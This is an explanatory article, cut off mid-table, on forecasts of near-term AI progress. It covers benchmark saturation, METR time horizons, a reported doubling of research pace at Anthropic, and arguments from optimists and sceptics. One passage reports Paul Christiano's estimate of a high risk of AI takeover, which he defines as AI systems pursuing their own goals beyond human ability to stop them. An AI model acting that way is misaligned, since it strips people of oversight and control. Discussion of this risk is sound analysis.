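# Forecasting near-term AI progress, and what users' experience says about it

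## What is being forecast, and what the disagreement is about

Near-term forecasts of AI progress are predictions about what AI systems will be able to do over roughly the next one to three years, and what effects they will have. Nearly all of these forecasts now concern large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, code and images, and which people use to answer questions, write software and do office work. Several new generations of models can appear in that time, and anyone can soon check whether a forecast was right.

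People disagree widely about that window. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. The magazine Mother Jones collected his remark with several like it. Other people use the same companies' products every day and see a tool that helps with some things and botches others. Still others accept that the models keep getting better but expect offices and economies to change slowly.

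Much of the public argument is about a larger target, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND, drafted by language models and checked by the researchers. It takes AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and it also lists eight definitions in circulation. Differing definitions are one reason two people can give dates for AGI decades apart without disagreeing about any fact.

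### Models, chatbots and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves its own successors) cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's claim that companies hold models stronger than any they sell, and that a recent acceleration is visible only when those models are counted. If he is right, the public is judging the pace of progress without data on the strongest models.

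A chatbot answers a message and stops, while an agent uses tools to take many steps on its own. For example, an agent can run a program, read the error, change the code and try again, or it can browse the web and fill in a form. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programmers. The same model can be used in both a chatbot and an agent, so what a person sees depends on the product and the subscription as well as the model.

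The strongest models mostly cost money. FORSMILE's Japanese weekly digest *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers in Codex and ChatGPT Work; it does not list free accounts. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans, but Pro subscribers have to buy credits to use it. Some agent features are free, though. The same month, Google began to give users in six countries, including the United States and India, a free feature that carries out multi-step jobs in the background, as the news aggregator HeadTopics reported in *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*.

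### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, people can use the scores to compare this year's model with last year's. This works until the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024 several models scored over 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach. From there a new model can gain only a few points, however much better it is, so progress will seem to have stalled to anyone who watches only that benchmark.

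Researchers respond with harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Sarma and colleagues report scores of 8% for an early model, OpenAI's o1, and 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. A year later Anthropic claimed 74.2% for Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which copies the figure from Anthropic's own table. Fable 5.2 could use tools, so its score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. They can mislead even before then, because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to the measures the public follows.

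One remedy is to pool many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. But pooling does not supply harder tasks, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has largely run out of sufficiently hard tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

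### Level, rate and effect

Someone who calls AI overrated may mean that today's models are poor, that they have stopped getting better, or that they will have little effect on work and the economy. Sarma and colleagues draw a related distinction between when a capability first exists, when companies build it into widely used products, and when it shows up in productivity or employment. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 can both be right.

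The level of AI capability is hard to state as one number because capability is jagged, meaning that a model may be very strong at one task and weak at another that looks no harder to a human. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes models that complete software tasks that would take a professional a day or more, yet run a small café badly. He argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that nobody can yet tell whether that gap is closing. Two users with different jobs can therefore give honest but opposite reports on the same model.

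The most quoted measure of the rate of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. *The unseen acceleration* (2025), an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives METR's figures for software tasks: 41 minutes for the best model available at Christmas 2024, and 2 hours 53 minutes for the best that METR had tested a year later. The time horizon therefore doubled slightly more than twice in a year, or once every six months or just under.

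With exponential growth, an error in the level affects a forecast less than an error in the rate. Suppose the published horizons are ten times too long. Wiblin thinks an error that large is possible for some tasks, because METR times people who are new to the software in question, and someone who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the error would delay any given milestone by about 13 months at the four-month doubling time Wiblin gives for the period since mid-2024, or by 23 months at the earlier doubling time of seven months. Over three years, by contrast, a four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 512 and a seven-month one by about 35. This calculation holds only while the trend continues, and only for the kinds of task the trend covers, so someone whose work is nothing like software has good reason not to apply it.

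A technology's effects come later than its capabilities, and nobody knows how much later they will come for AI. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before the gains showed across whole sectors. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but people can use a tool widely before it has much effect. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. Departments whose tasks had gained most on a benchmark tended to increase their use faster, but the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, weak enough that it could be due to chance. These figures count requests to OpenAI's own products. They do not measure the uplift economists want to know, which is how much faster or more productive people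 are with AI than without it.

The positions combine freely:

| Position | Level now | Rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let down by the tools, expects them to improve fast | Low | High | Large |
| Accepts fast progress, expects slow change outside the laboratory | High or rising | High | Small or late |
| Impressed today, doubts that the pace can last | High | Falling | Moderate |
| Unimpressed throughout | Low | Low | Small |

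Mowshowitz expects AI research to speed up dangerously in 2027. Yet in *AI #197*, from early December 2026, he judged that GPT-6.2 Astra "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept working mostly with a competitor's older model. The disappointing release did not change his forecast, because the forecast did not depend on it.

Sarma and colleagues call people who accept the capabilities but doubt the consequences "economic skeptics". They point to regulation, the cost of reorganising a firm, or resistance from workers. Critics whose case Mother Jones reports instead question whether the pace of progress can last. Recent gains came with enormous increases in money and computing power, and these critics do not assume those increases will continue.

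The three questions are separate, but an answer to one can change the answer to another. Revenue from customers pays for the chips on which companies train the next models, so a large effect supports a high rate of progress. AI that helps with AI research would raise the rate directly. Slow adoption can slow progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's argument that the makers of a travel-booking agent or a self-driving car have to learn from its failures in real conditions, and people are reluctant to be the test subjects.

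A forecast of AI's effects can also depend on an unstated assumption about the rate of progress. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reconstructs the calculation. About 20% of American tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models; automating 23% of those would be cost-effective, a share taken from a study of computer vision; and automation would cut the cost of each by about 15%. The affected share is therefore 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of tasks, each with a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%, for a total gain of roughly 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that improves but otherwise remains what it was in 2024. He objects that the list of exposed tasks will change over a decade, so he and Acemoglu disagree about the rate of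 progress before any question of economics arises.

Sorting claims this way removes some of the disagreement, but much remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Ways of forecasting

Trend extrapolation extends the trend in a quantity that has been measured for some years, such as computing power or benchmark scores, as Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* does. Forecasters use causal models to estimate when a milestone would follow from the factors that drive progress, such as computing power, research staff and the help that AI gives them. Surveys and forecasting platforms pool dates and probabilities from AI researchers or experienced forecasters. A scenario describes one possible course of events in enough detail for readers to examine each step. The best known is *AI 2027*,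 which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025.

Erdil offers a rule for choosing among them. Extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence. For tasks it cannot do at all, there is no trend to extrapolate, so he would reason instead from how much computation the human brain needs, how much training data exists and how hard it is to tell success from failure. He reprints a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do at the time, which omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. Most forecasts over one to three years concern abilities that AI already has in some form, which favours extrapolation. The rule gives less reason to trust extrapolation for running a business or managing staff, where good measurements are scarce.

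Surveys have their own weakness, because the answers depend on how the questions are worded. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers were asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median date for an even chance was 2047. When asked about the full automation of labour, researchers gave 2116. Part of the difference is the gap between capability and effect, since automating labour also requires employers to put the machines to work. But 69 years is a lot to explain that way, and Sarma and colleagues attribute much of it to framing.

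### How opinion swung, 2025–2026

Wiblin says that moods about AI have risen and fallen since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology, and the last two years support his claim.

- Early 2025: Models that reason at length before answering raised expectations, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI (Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, calls the period a great contraction of timelines).
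- August 2025: OpenAI released GPT-5, which was on the existing trend in capability and which the public took for a flop. By October the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy was calling agents "slop" and giving them another decade.
- Late November 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and over December programmers in large numbers, Karpathy among them, found that they could leave substantial projects to it. Transformer warned that most people, who never use a coding agent, could not see the change.
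- February to November 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other on 5 February, and OpenAI alone followed with new families in April, July and September. In ten days of November, by TecAdmin's count, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each brought out a new flagship.
- November 2026: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress there at very roughly twice its earlier pace, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of catastrophe within six months. Sceptics answered that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and OpenAI, on a similar measure of its own models, found only a small increase.

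## The case for expecting continued rapid gains

People who expect AI to keep improving fast argue that capabilities have risen for years on several measures, that the computing power, money and research effort behind them are still growing, and that nothing has yet stopped the rise. They add that AI now does part of the research that produces the next AI, so progress may speed up further. Someone who accepts all of this except the speed-up will expect progress to continue at its current pace, with stronger models every few months. Forecasts of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) in 2027 depend on the speed-up.

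### From rising scores to faster research

The best-known evidence is the growing length of the software tasks that models can complete. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, adds evidence from a Center for AI Safety test made up of other kinds of work, freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI systems did acceptably rose from less than 2% to about 40% in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Christiano also thinks the advances AI brought to mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade.

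These measures are less independent than they look, because most use tasks whose results are easy to check, and developers train their models on such tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's own index may overstate real improvement for this reason. The freelance jobs best address this concern because they resemble paid work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has believed since 2017 that a short list of ingredients matters for AI progress, chiefly computing power, plenty of good data, and long training toward a goal that scales. If this "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis," as he calls it, is right, larger inputs should keep producing better models. In 2025, Erdil expected the total computing power used to develop AI to grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. But in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We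 are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pointed out that earlier models improved along public curves that held over many orders of magnitude of computing power. Nobody has published such a curve for reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that companies have since scaled up. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much improvement the next tenfold increase will bring.

Christiano concedes that the present pace cannot last indefinitely, but he sees "no evidence" of a slowdown within four years and thinks another ten years of progress reasonably likely, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). METR likewise saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Its researchers were not confident of this, because their understanding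 of the obstacles changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks. The fact that a trend has not yet slowed is limited evidence that it will continue, since the same was true of past trends before they stopped.

Christiano described the last step, a feedback loop, in September 2026, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. AI systems take over AI research and improve the algorithms and training methods. The resulting models are better researchers, so they find the next improvements sooner. But improvements also get harder to find, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas, however many researchers there are. If AI research improves quickly enough to overcome both obstacles, progress accelerates. Christiano thought full automation could then bring more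 algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, though he called the evidence uncertain.

In November he offered mathematics as a preview and asked what would happen if machine learning research had a similar surge. He granted that machine learning research is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but it also gets far more attention and investment. The comparison is weakest on computing power, because a mathematician can often check a proof with little of it, while someone with a new training method has to train a model to find out whether it works. Nobody has yet observed the full loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Even at Anthropic, researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

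### Why present abilities are a poor guide

Erdil argued in March 2025 that when AI cannot yet do a task at all, forecasters who start from present abilities will badly underestimate future progress.

Erdil argues that forecasters have repeatedly expected only better versions of existing systems. In 2013 Frey and Osborne, in an influential paper on which jobs computers could take over, reasoned that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Deep learning, in which a program learns from examples, overturned that within a decade. From 2012 to 2019 the dominant systems were good at prediction, so some economists described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Models that write text and draw pictures followed. Erdil thinks that people who now foresee only better and cheaper chatbots are repeating the mistake. He also expects most of AI's future economic gains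 to come from tasks it cannot yet do, in which case a forecast that leaves those tasks out will miss most of the effect.

For such tasks Erdil starts from the human brain, which is proof that some physical system can do them. He derives four things that should together be enough to build a machine that can do them too:

- Computing power to run it: about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what researchers estimate for the brain.
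- Computing power to train it: about 10²⁴ operations, since a person has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds by the age of 30.
- Training data: as much as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.
- A learning algorithm as good as the brain's. It must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because it has to fit in the genome, and a search like evolution's should find it with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics.

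Erdil thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks but lack the algorithm. He does not know how much computing power they will need to find it, so he spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between what they have already used and 10⁴⁵ operations. If they have used 10³⁰, his highest estimate, 15 factors of ten remain. A 1,000-fold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves that in case the model is wrong, leaving 10% for human-level AI by 2030. He then says the real figure should be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

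Erdil is right that a model's failure at someone's task today does not show that models will still fail at it in three years, though many users infer this. In December 2026, Mowshowitz similarly wrote that anyone who lists the only things AI will do "is reasoning from a bad premise". Erdil's approach also led him to predict that AI would master scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because he thinks human brains are much less efficient at science. A well-known 2023 study, by contrast, had treated scientific skill as protection against automation by language models. Erdil's prediction has done fairly well, and the surge in mathematics fits it, although models were already improving fast at mathematics when he wrote.

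His history is weaker support than it looks. He chose the examples, and the forecasters in them mostly projected forward from a description of AI at the time. Their failure gives little reason to distrust a measured trend such as the time horizon. His example of a forecast based on a measured trend has not failed yet. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and put human-level AI a century or more away.

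Human brains could do all these tasks in 1990 too, so the argument from the brain gives no reason to expect the missing abilities in 2027 rather than 2060. The date comes from Erdil's assumptions about the search, and he has little data to determine them. His 20% would become 30% if the upper limit were 10⁴⁰ operations, and 16% if developers had so far used only 10²⁶, the bottom of his range. He also warns against relying on the present rate of progress beyond a few years, so his essay does not support extending the pace of late 2026 into the 2030s.

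### Who expects what

Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027, but he has moved his forecast both later and earlier. At the end of 2025 he thought progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and forecast "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026 his median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland said in November that his median for AI that can take over AI research had moved from about 2030 to 2027. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the group named METR's report as the biggest single influence on its forecasts, so a good part of the shift rests on one study whose main evidence is not public.

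Ajeya Cotra of METR is more guarded. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

Christiano set out his forecast most fully in the Hinton Lectures, three public lectures in Toronto that began on 9 November, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him telling Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. His view had shifted because of how well AI systems now do at research in computer science and mathematics, and because of METR's findings at Anthropic. He raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from about 50% in September to about two-thirds by November, based on data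 he called low-confidence. He admitted that his clearest past mistake had been to expect slower progress.

His warnings about catastrophe are a separate forecast, because they also depend on whether people can control such systems. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and humans can no longer stop them. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He stresses that he has no quantitative model or comparable past events to go on, and that any number here is a subjective opinion. His own figures also imply that superintelligence probably won't arrive by November 2027.

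Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He was 90% confident that within ten years there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for huge numbers of AIs working at the level of top experts. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, observes that Anthropic does not invest as if it fully shared this optimism. He thinks some caution is necessary because a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by overextending.

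At the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" but promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The Decoder guessed that he saw GPT-5.5 as a base for stronger reasoning models, as GPT-4o had been for o1 and o3. In November, OpenAI's own measure still showed only a small speed-up.

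Others also expect large changes, but later. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports Patel's prediction that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it happened by the end of 2028. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's report, because small errors in estimating the rate of acceleration lead to large errors in predicted dates.

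In *AI #194* Mowshowitz also advises readers to be ready for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. He argues that people who warned of a dramatic 2027 should lose some credibility, but not all of it, if the year is uneventful. How much they should lose depends on the probability they gave. If one forecaster gave a dramatic 2027 a 45% chance and another gave it 5%, an uneventful year would favour the second by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7 to one. If the first had said 90%, the ratio would be 9.5 to one.

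### The charge of self-interest

Many of these people work for AI companies or for groups that need the companies' cooperation, and critics suspect that they gain from the claim. When METR published its report, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial share sale ever. Gizmodo pointed out that urgency helps safety organisations raise money, but thought it cynical to consider only that motive. One member of Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project came from an investment firm with an early stake in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The circle is also small (Cotra and Christiano, for instance, are married), and agreement among people who know each other well is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

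Some of the forecasters have put their own interests at risk. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was willing to lose about $2 million in shares to stay free to criticise the company, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). A day after joining OpenAI's board, Christiano said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei called for slower progress two months before Anthropic's planned share sale. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the laboratories. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, whereas a company trying to exaggerate its progress would have overstated it.

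All this is good evidence that these people believe what they say, but they could still be wrong. METR still relies on the companies for access and free use of their models, and one co-author of its report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Anthropic also decided what the public could read. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anyone can examine public test scores and published proofs, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the claim that AI has doubled the pace inside Anthropic.

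## The case for being unimpressed

Critics are unimpressed by AI for different reasons. Some think language models lack an ability that more training will not give them, some think AI's large effects are decades away, and some think developers cannot sustain the increases in computing power behind recent gains. The events of 2026 affect the case for each view differently.

### A missing ability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks, the learning programs behind ChatGPT, are not enough by themselves. He thinks learning from examples makes them good at recognising patterns but poor at planning and at applying rules to unfamiliar cases, and that they may answer a question correctly only because they have imitated answers to similar ones. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports an October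 2025 lecture in which he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said he had been hearing for a quarter of a century that a little more data would solve the problem.

One of Marcus's main pieces of evidence is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A person who has grasped the procedure can repeat it for a taller stack. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that language models solved the puzzle with a few disks but failed with more. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* adds a 2026 experiment from Tufts University on models that control robots. On a three-block version of the puzzle, a hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which the hybrid had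 not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time, and neither of the neural models finished the task.

Neither experiment tested the frontier models of late 2026. More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it in September 2026, or 99% with a different harness, the program that surrounds a model and carries out its requests. The test's organisers reported that Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each environment and how its controls worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted reports that the model was "a genuine advance". He also felt vindicated, having campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds such descriptions. His objection is now weaker than the one he drew from the Tower of Hanoi. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability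 is, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

Marcus can reply that the companies improved their systems by taking his advice. According to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he says they have surrounded their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and do not want to admit it. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, which is more than 500,000 lines long. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model generates a request for an action and the program performs it. In the expert systems of the 1980s, programmers wrote out a specialist's knowledge as rules. A harness instead manages permissions, tools and memory, and the knowledge of the subject comes from the model. Whether the combination is the kind of hybrid Marcus wanted is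 debatable, but a forecaster has little reason to care which part of a product a new ability comes from. If Marcus is right, developers have already found a way around the obstacle he described.

Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he wrote on 13 November that the systems "remain poor at following instructions" and that companies were rehiring people after making extravagant claims for AI. Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, supports him on instructions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz had thought that problem was over, though. If earlier language models did better, the fault probably lies in how OpenAI trained this one and not in language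 models as such.

Factual errors have become rarer but have not disappeared. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that the New York Times had found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about AI and truth. It also noted that checking a model's answers can use up the time the model saved.

A simple model from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows how agents can improve quickly and still be hard to trust. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. An agent that completes 70-minute tasks half the time will then complete one-minute tasks 99% of the time, because 0.5^(1/70) is about 0.99. These task lengths are the agent's 50% and 99% horizons, and in this model they double together. If they double every four months, a user who needs 99% reliability would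 wait about two years for that horizon to grow from one minute to an hour. On this model, unreliability reflects the current level of AI and is not evidence against rapid progress. The actual 99% horizon is very uncertain. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which finds that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the 99% horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

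Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks language models are limited because text is a poor substitute for experience of the physical world. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that developers will not reach human-level AI just by scaling up these models. He describes a language model as a system with a gigantic memory that retrieves what it has stored and does not invent new solutions. A typical one trains on about 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. Yet a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model was trained on.

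The part of this argument about invention now looks wrong, because it is hard to attribute the mathematics of October 2026 to retrieval if Christiano is even roughly right about its importance. The part about the physical world is still open, because a system can prove theorems without knowing how to do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that models do not learn on the job. A new employee may be of little use in the first weeks, but becomes valuable by learning how the firm works and correcting small mistakes. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training. It can follow a correction in the text it is reading, but the correction is gone in the next session unless someone supplies it again. Harnesses now store some notes and feed them back to the model, which helps with facts and preferences that someone can write down, but much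 less with the judgment an employee gains from practice. Patel has since changed some of his views, but this limitation explains why people who use a model at work often find it impressive at first and no better after months of use.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists learning on the job, planning, generalisation, reliability and other problems, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. Given the results on ARC-AGI-3, that claim is too strong for generalisation.

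Marcus, LeCun and Patel all deny that AI is as close to human ability as test scores suggest, though they do not dispute the measured gains. Models could still gain the abilities they now lack. Marcus told an audience in December 2025 that language models are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Patel and Erdil have both described something that models lack, and both still expect large gains. The critics and optimists disagree largely about how long it will take to find what is missing, and listing the failures of present models cannot settle that.

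### Fast progress, slow effects

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan said in Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

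Their argument follows an invention from the laboratory into ordinary life. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example for each step:

- Invention: researchers develop a new method or capability, such as the large language model.
- Innovation: companies build a product on it, such as a code editor with AI in it.
- Early adoption: people start to use the product, for instance to make simple apps for themselves.
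- Adaptation: people reorganise what they do around the technology. His example is software tailored to each individual.

A new model directly speeds up only the first step, and Narayanan points out that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful. He expects the large effects to come over decades, however fast capability scores rise, because he sees so many bottlenecks in the later steps.

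The argument therefore concerns effect. It is compatible with a high level and a high rate, so a disappointing model is no evidence for it. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product update changed their view of where AI was heading.

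By late 2026 even some critics of the hype had conceded that the forecasts of AI capability were right. In November the political commentator Richard Hanania wrote that people who predicted AI would get much better very fast "have clearly been correct". He finds the lack of disruptive change "even more puzzling" as a result, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. The AI commentator Alberto takes a similar position in the September essay *GPT-6 Astra*, writing that "the only benchmark left is reality" while having "zero doubt" that the model is a great achievement.

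The missing growth is evidence against anyone who expected economic effects to follow capabilities within months. Yascha Mounk, who conducted the 2026 interview, remembers a now-famous Silicon Valley figure pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. But a forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 and one who expects gradual change over decades can both predict a fairly ordinary economy in 2026, so seeing one gives little reason to favor either forecast. The missing growth is not much of a puzzle for Narayanan either, since he predicts long delays. If capabilities keep rising and growth is still ordinary in 2030, that will be much stronger evidence for his view.

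The way people use AI today fits his account. The analyst Benedict Evans wrote in February 2026 that AI has not changed the lives of people who use it a couple of times a week at most (quoted in Willison (2026)). At least 90% of OpenAI's users do not pay. OpenAI speaks of a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them, and Evans suspects the company uses the phrase to avoid admitting that the product lacks a clear use. Vinsel told a meeting of historians in November that people were taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable (Vinsel (2026), *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). Both describe how people have used AI so far, and people may use it more as the products improve.

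In September, the blogger theahura replied to the thesis in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), arguing that if AI can eventually do everything a human can do, and do it better, then almost by definition no jobs will be left. In theahura's view, developers can keep closing the gaps in what AI can do by paying people to record themselves at work and training the next model on the recordings. This claim is about the end state, while Narayanan's main claim is about how long change takes, but the two are connected. Firms took decades to electrify because people had to redesign the factories. If AI could do the redesigning, manage other AIs and learn each firm's procedures by itself, adaptation would need much less human effort. Laws, customers' trust and the need for someone to be accountable could still cause delays.

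Narayanan (2026) allows for one kind of exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine learning researchers, he said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also noted that software engineers and AI researchers were having to adapt before other professions. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which bears on his exception but is far from runaway self-improvement. Evidence from 2026 so far makes the exception more important without undermining his argument about AI's effects.

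### Gains that cost too much to repeat

Ord argues that the current rate of AI progress will not last because developers have been achieving it in ways they cannot sustain. He does not say that AI is bad or that it has stopped improving.

Developers can use computing power at three stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, it learns through trial and reward. At inference, the finished model is run, and developers can use more computing power by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* says that the growth of pre-training stalled and that companies have turned to reinforcement learning since late 2024.

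All three give poor returns. On the published curves for pre-training, a model's prediction error falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05. To halve the error, a developer has to double the computing power 20 times, which is an increase of about a million-fold. Reinforcement learning looks worse than inference on the evidence Ord uses, a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its model o1. The charts show scores on a mathematics competition:

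| What OpenAI increased 100-fold | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | About 20% | About 80% |
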